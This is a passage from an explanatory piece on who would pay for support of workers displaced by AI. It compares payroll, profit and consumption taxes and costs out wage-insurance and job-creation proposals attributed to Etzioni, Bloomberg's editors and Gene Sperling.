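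Some help for beginners would be worthwhile whatever AI does to jobs. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports that Rachel Lipson has called for policies to support early-career workers even if the shock to jobs proves limited. Bloomberg's plan to change unemployment insurance could also help, since an employer might not keep an untested graduate.

### Who would pay if wages shrink?

Etzioni points out that the safety net depends on taxes on wages, which AI erodes. In a $30 trillion economy, each percentage point of income that moves from wages to profits is $300 billion. The government collects roughly $76 billion on that amount when it is paid as wages, through a 15.3% payroll tax and an income tax of about 10%. It would collect $63 billion on the same amount as profit taxed at 21%, or only $30 billion if deductions and foreign subsidiaries reduced the rate to 10%. The government would therefore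 lose between $13 billion and $46 billion a year for each percentage point, while more people claimed help.

Wage insurance might still pay for itself in a mild version of this future, because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits. If there were few jobs to return to, it would cost little but also help little. Etzioni would fund his top-ups by taxing labour and capital equally, while Bloomberg's editors would shift the tax base from wages to consumption. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling thinks full employment matters more than cash payments because it gives workers a choice of employers. Free-market critics would object to the government choosing the jobs, but his plan would at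 least help graduates with no previous wage to insure.

The tax needed to support displaced workers depends on which forecast is right. A 1% tax on $20 trillion of consumer spending would raise $200 billion a year. Paying the full $10,000 of wage insurance to all 10 million workers in the Goldman Sachs estimate would cost $100 billion in total, spread over several years. But if 30 million people lost $50,000 jobs and found no other work, replacing half their pay would cost $750 billion a year. That would require a tax of nearly 4% on consumer spending for as long as they were out of work.
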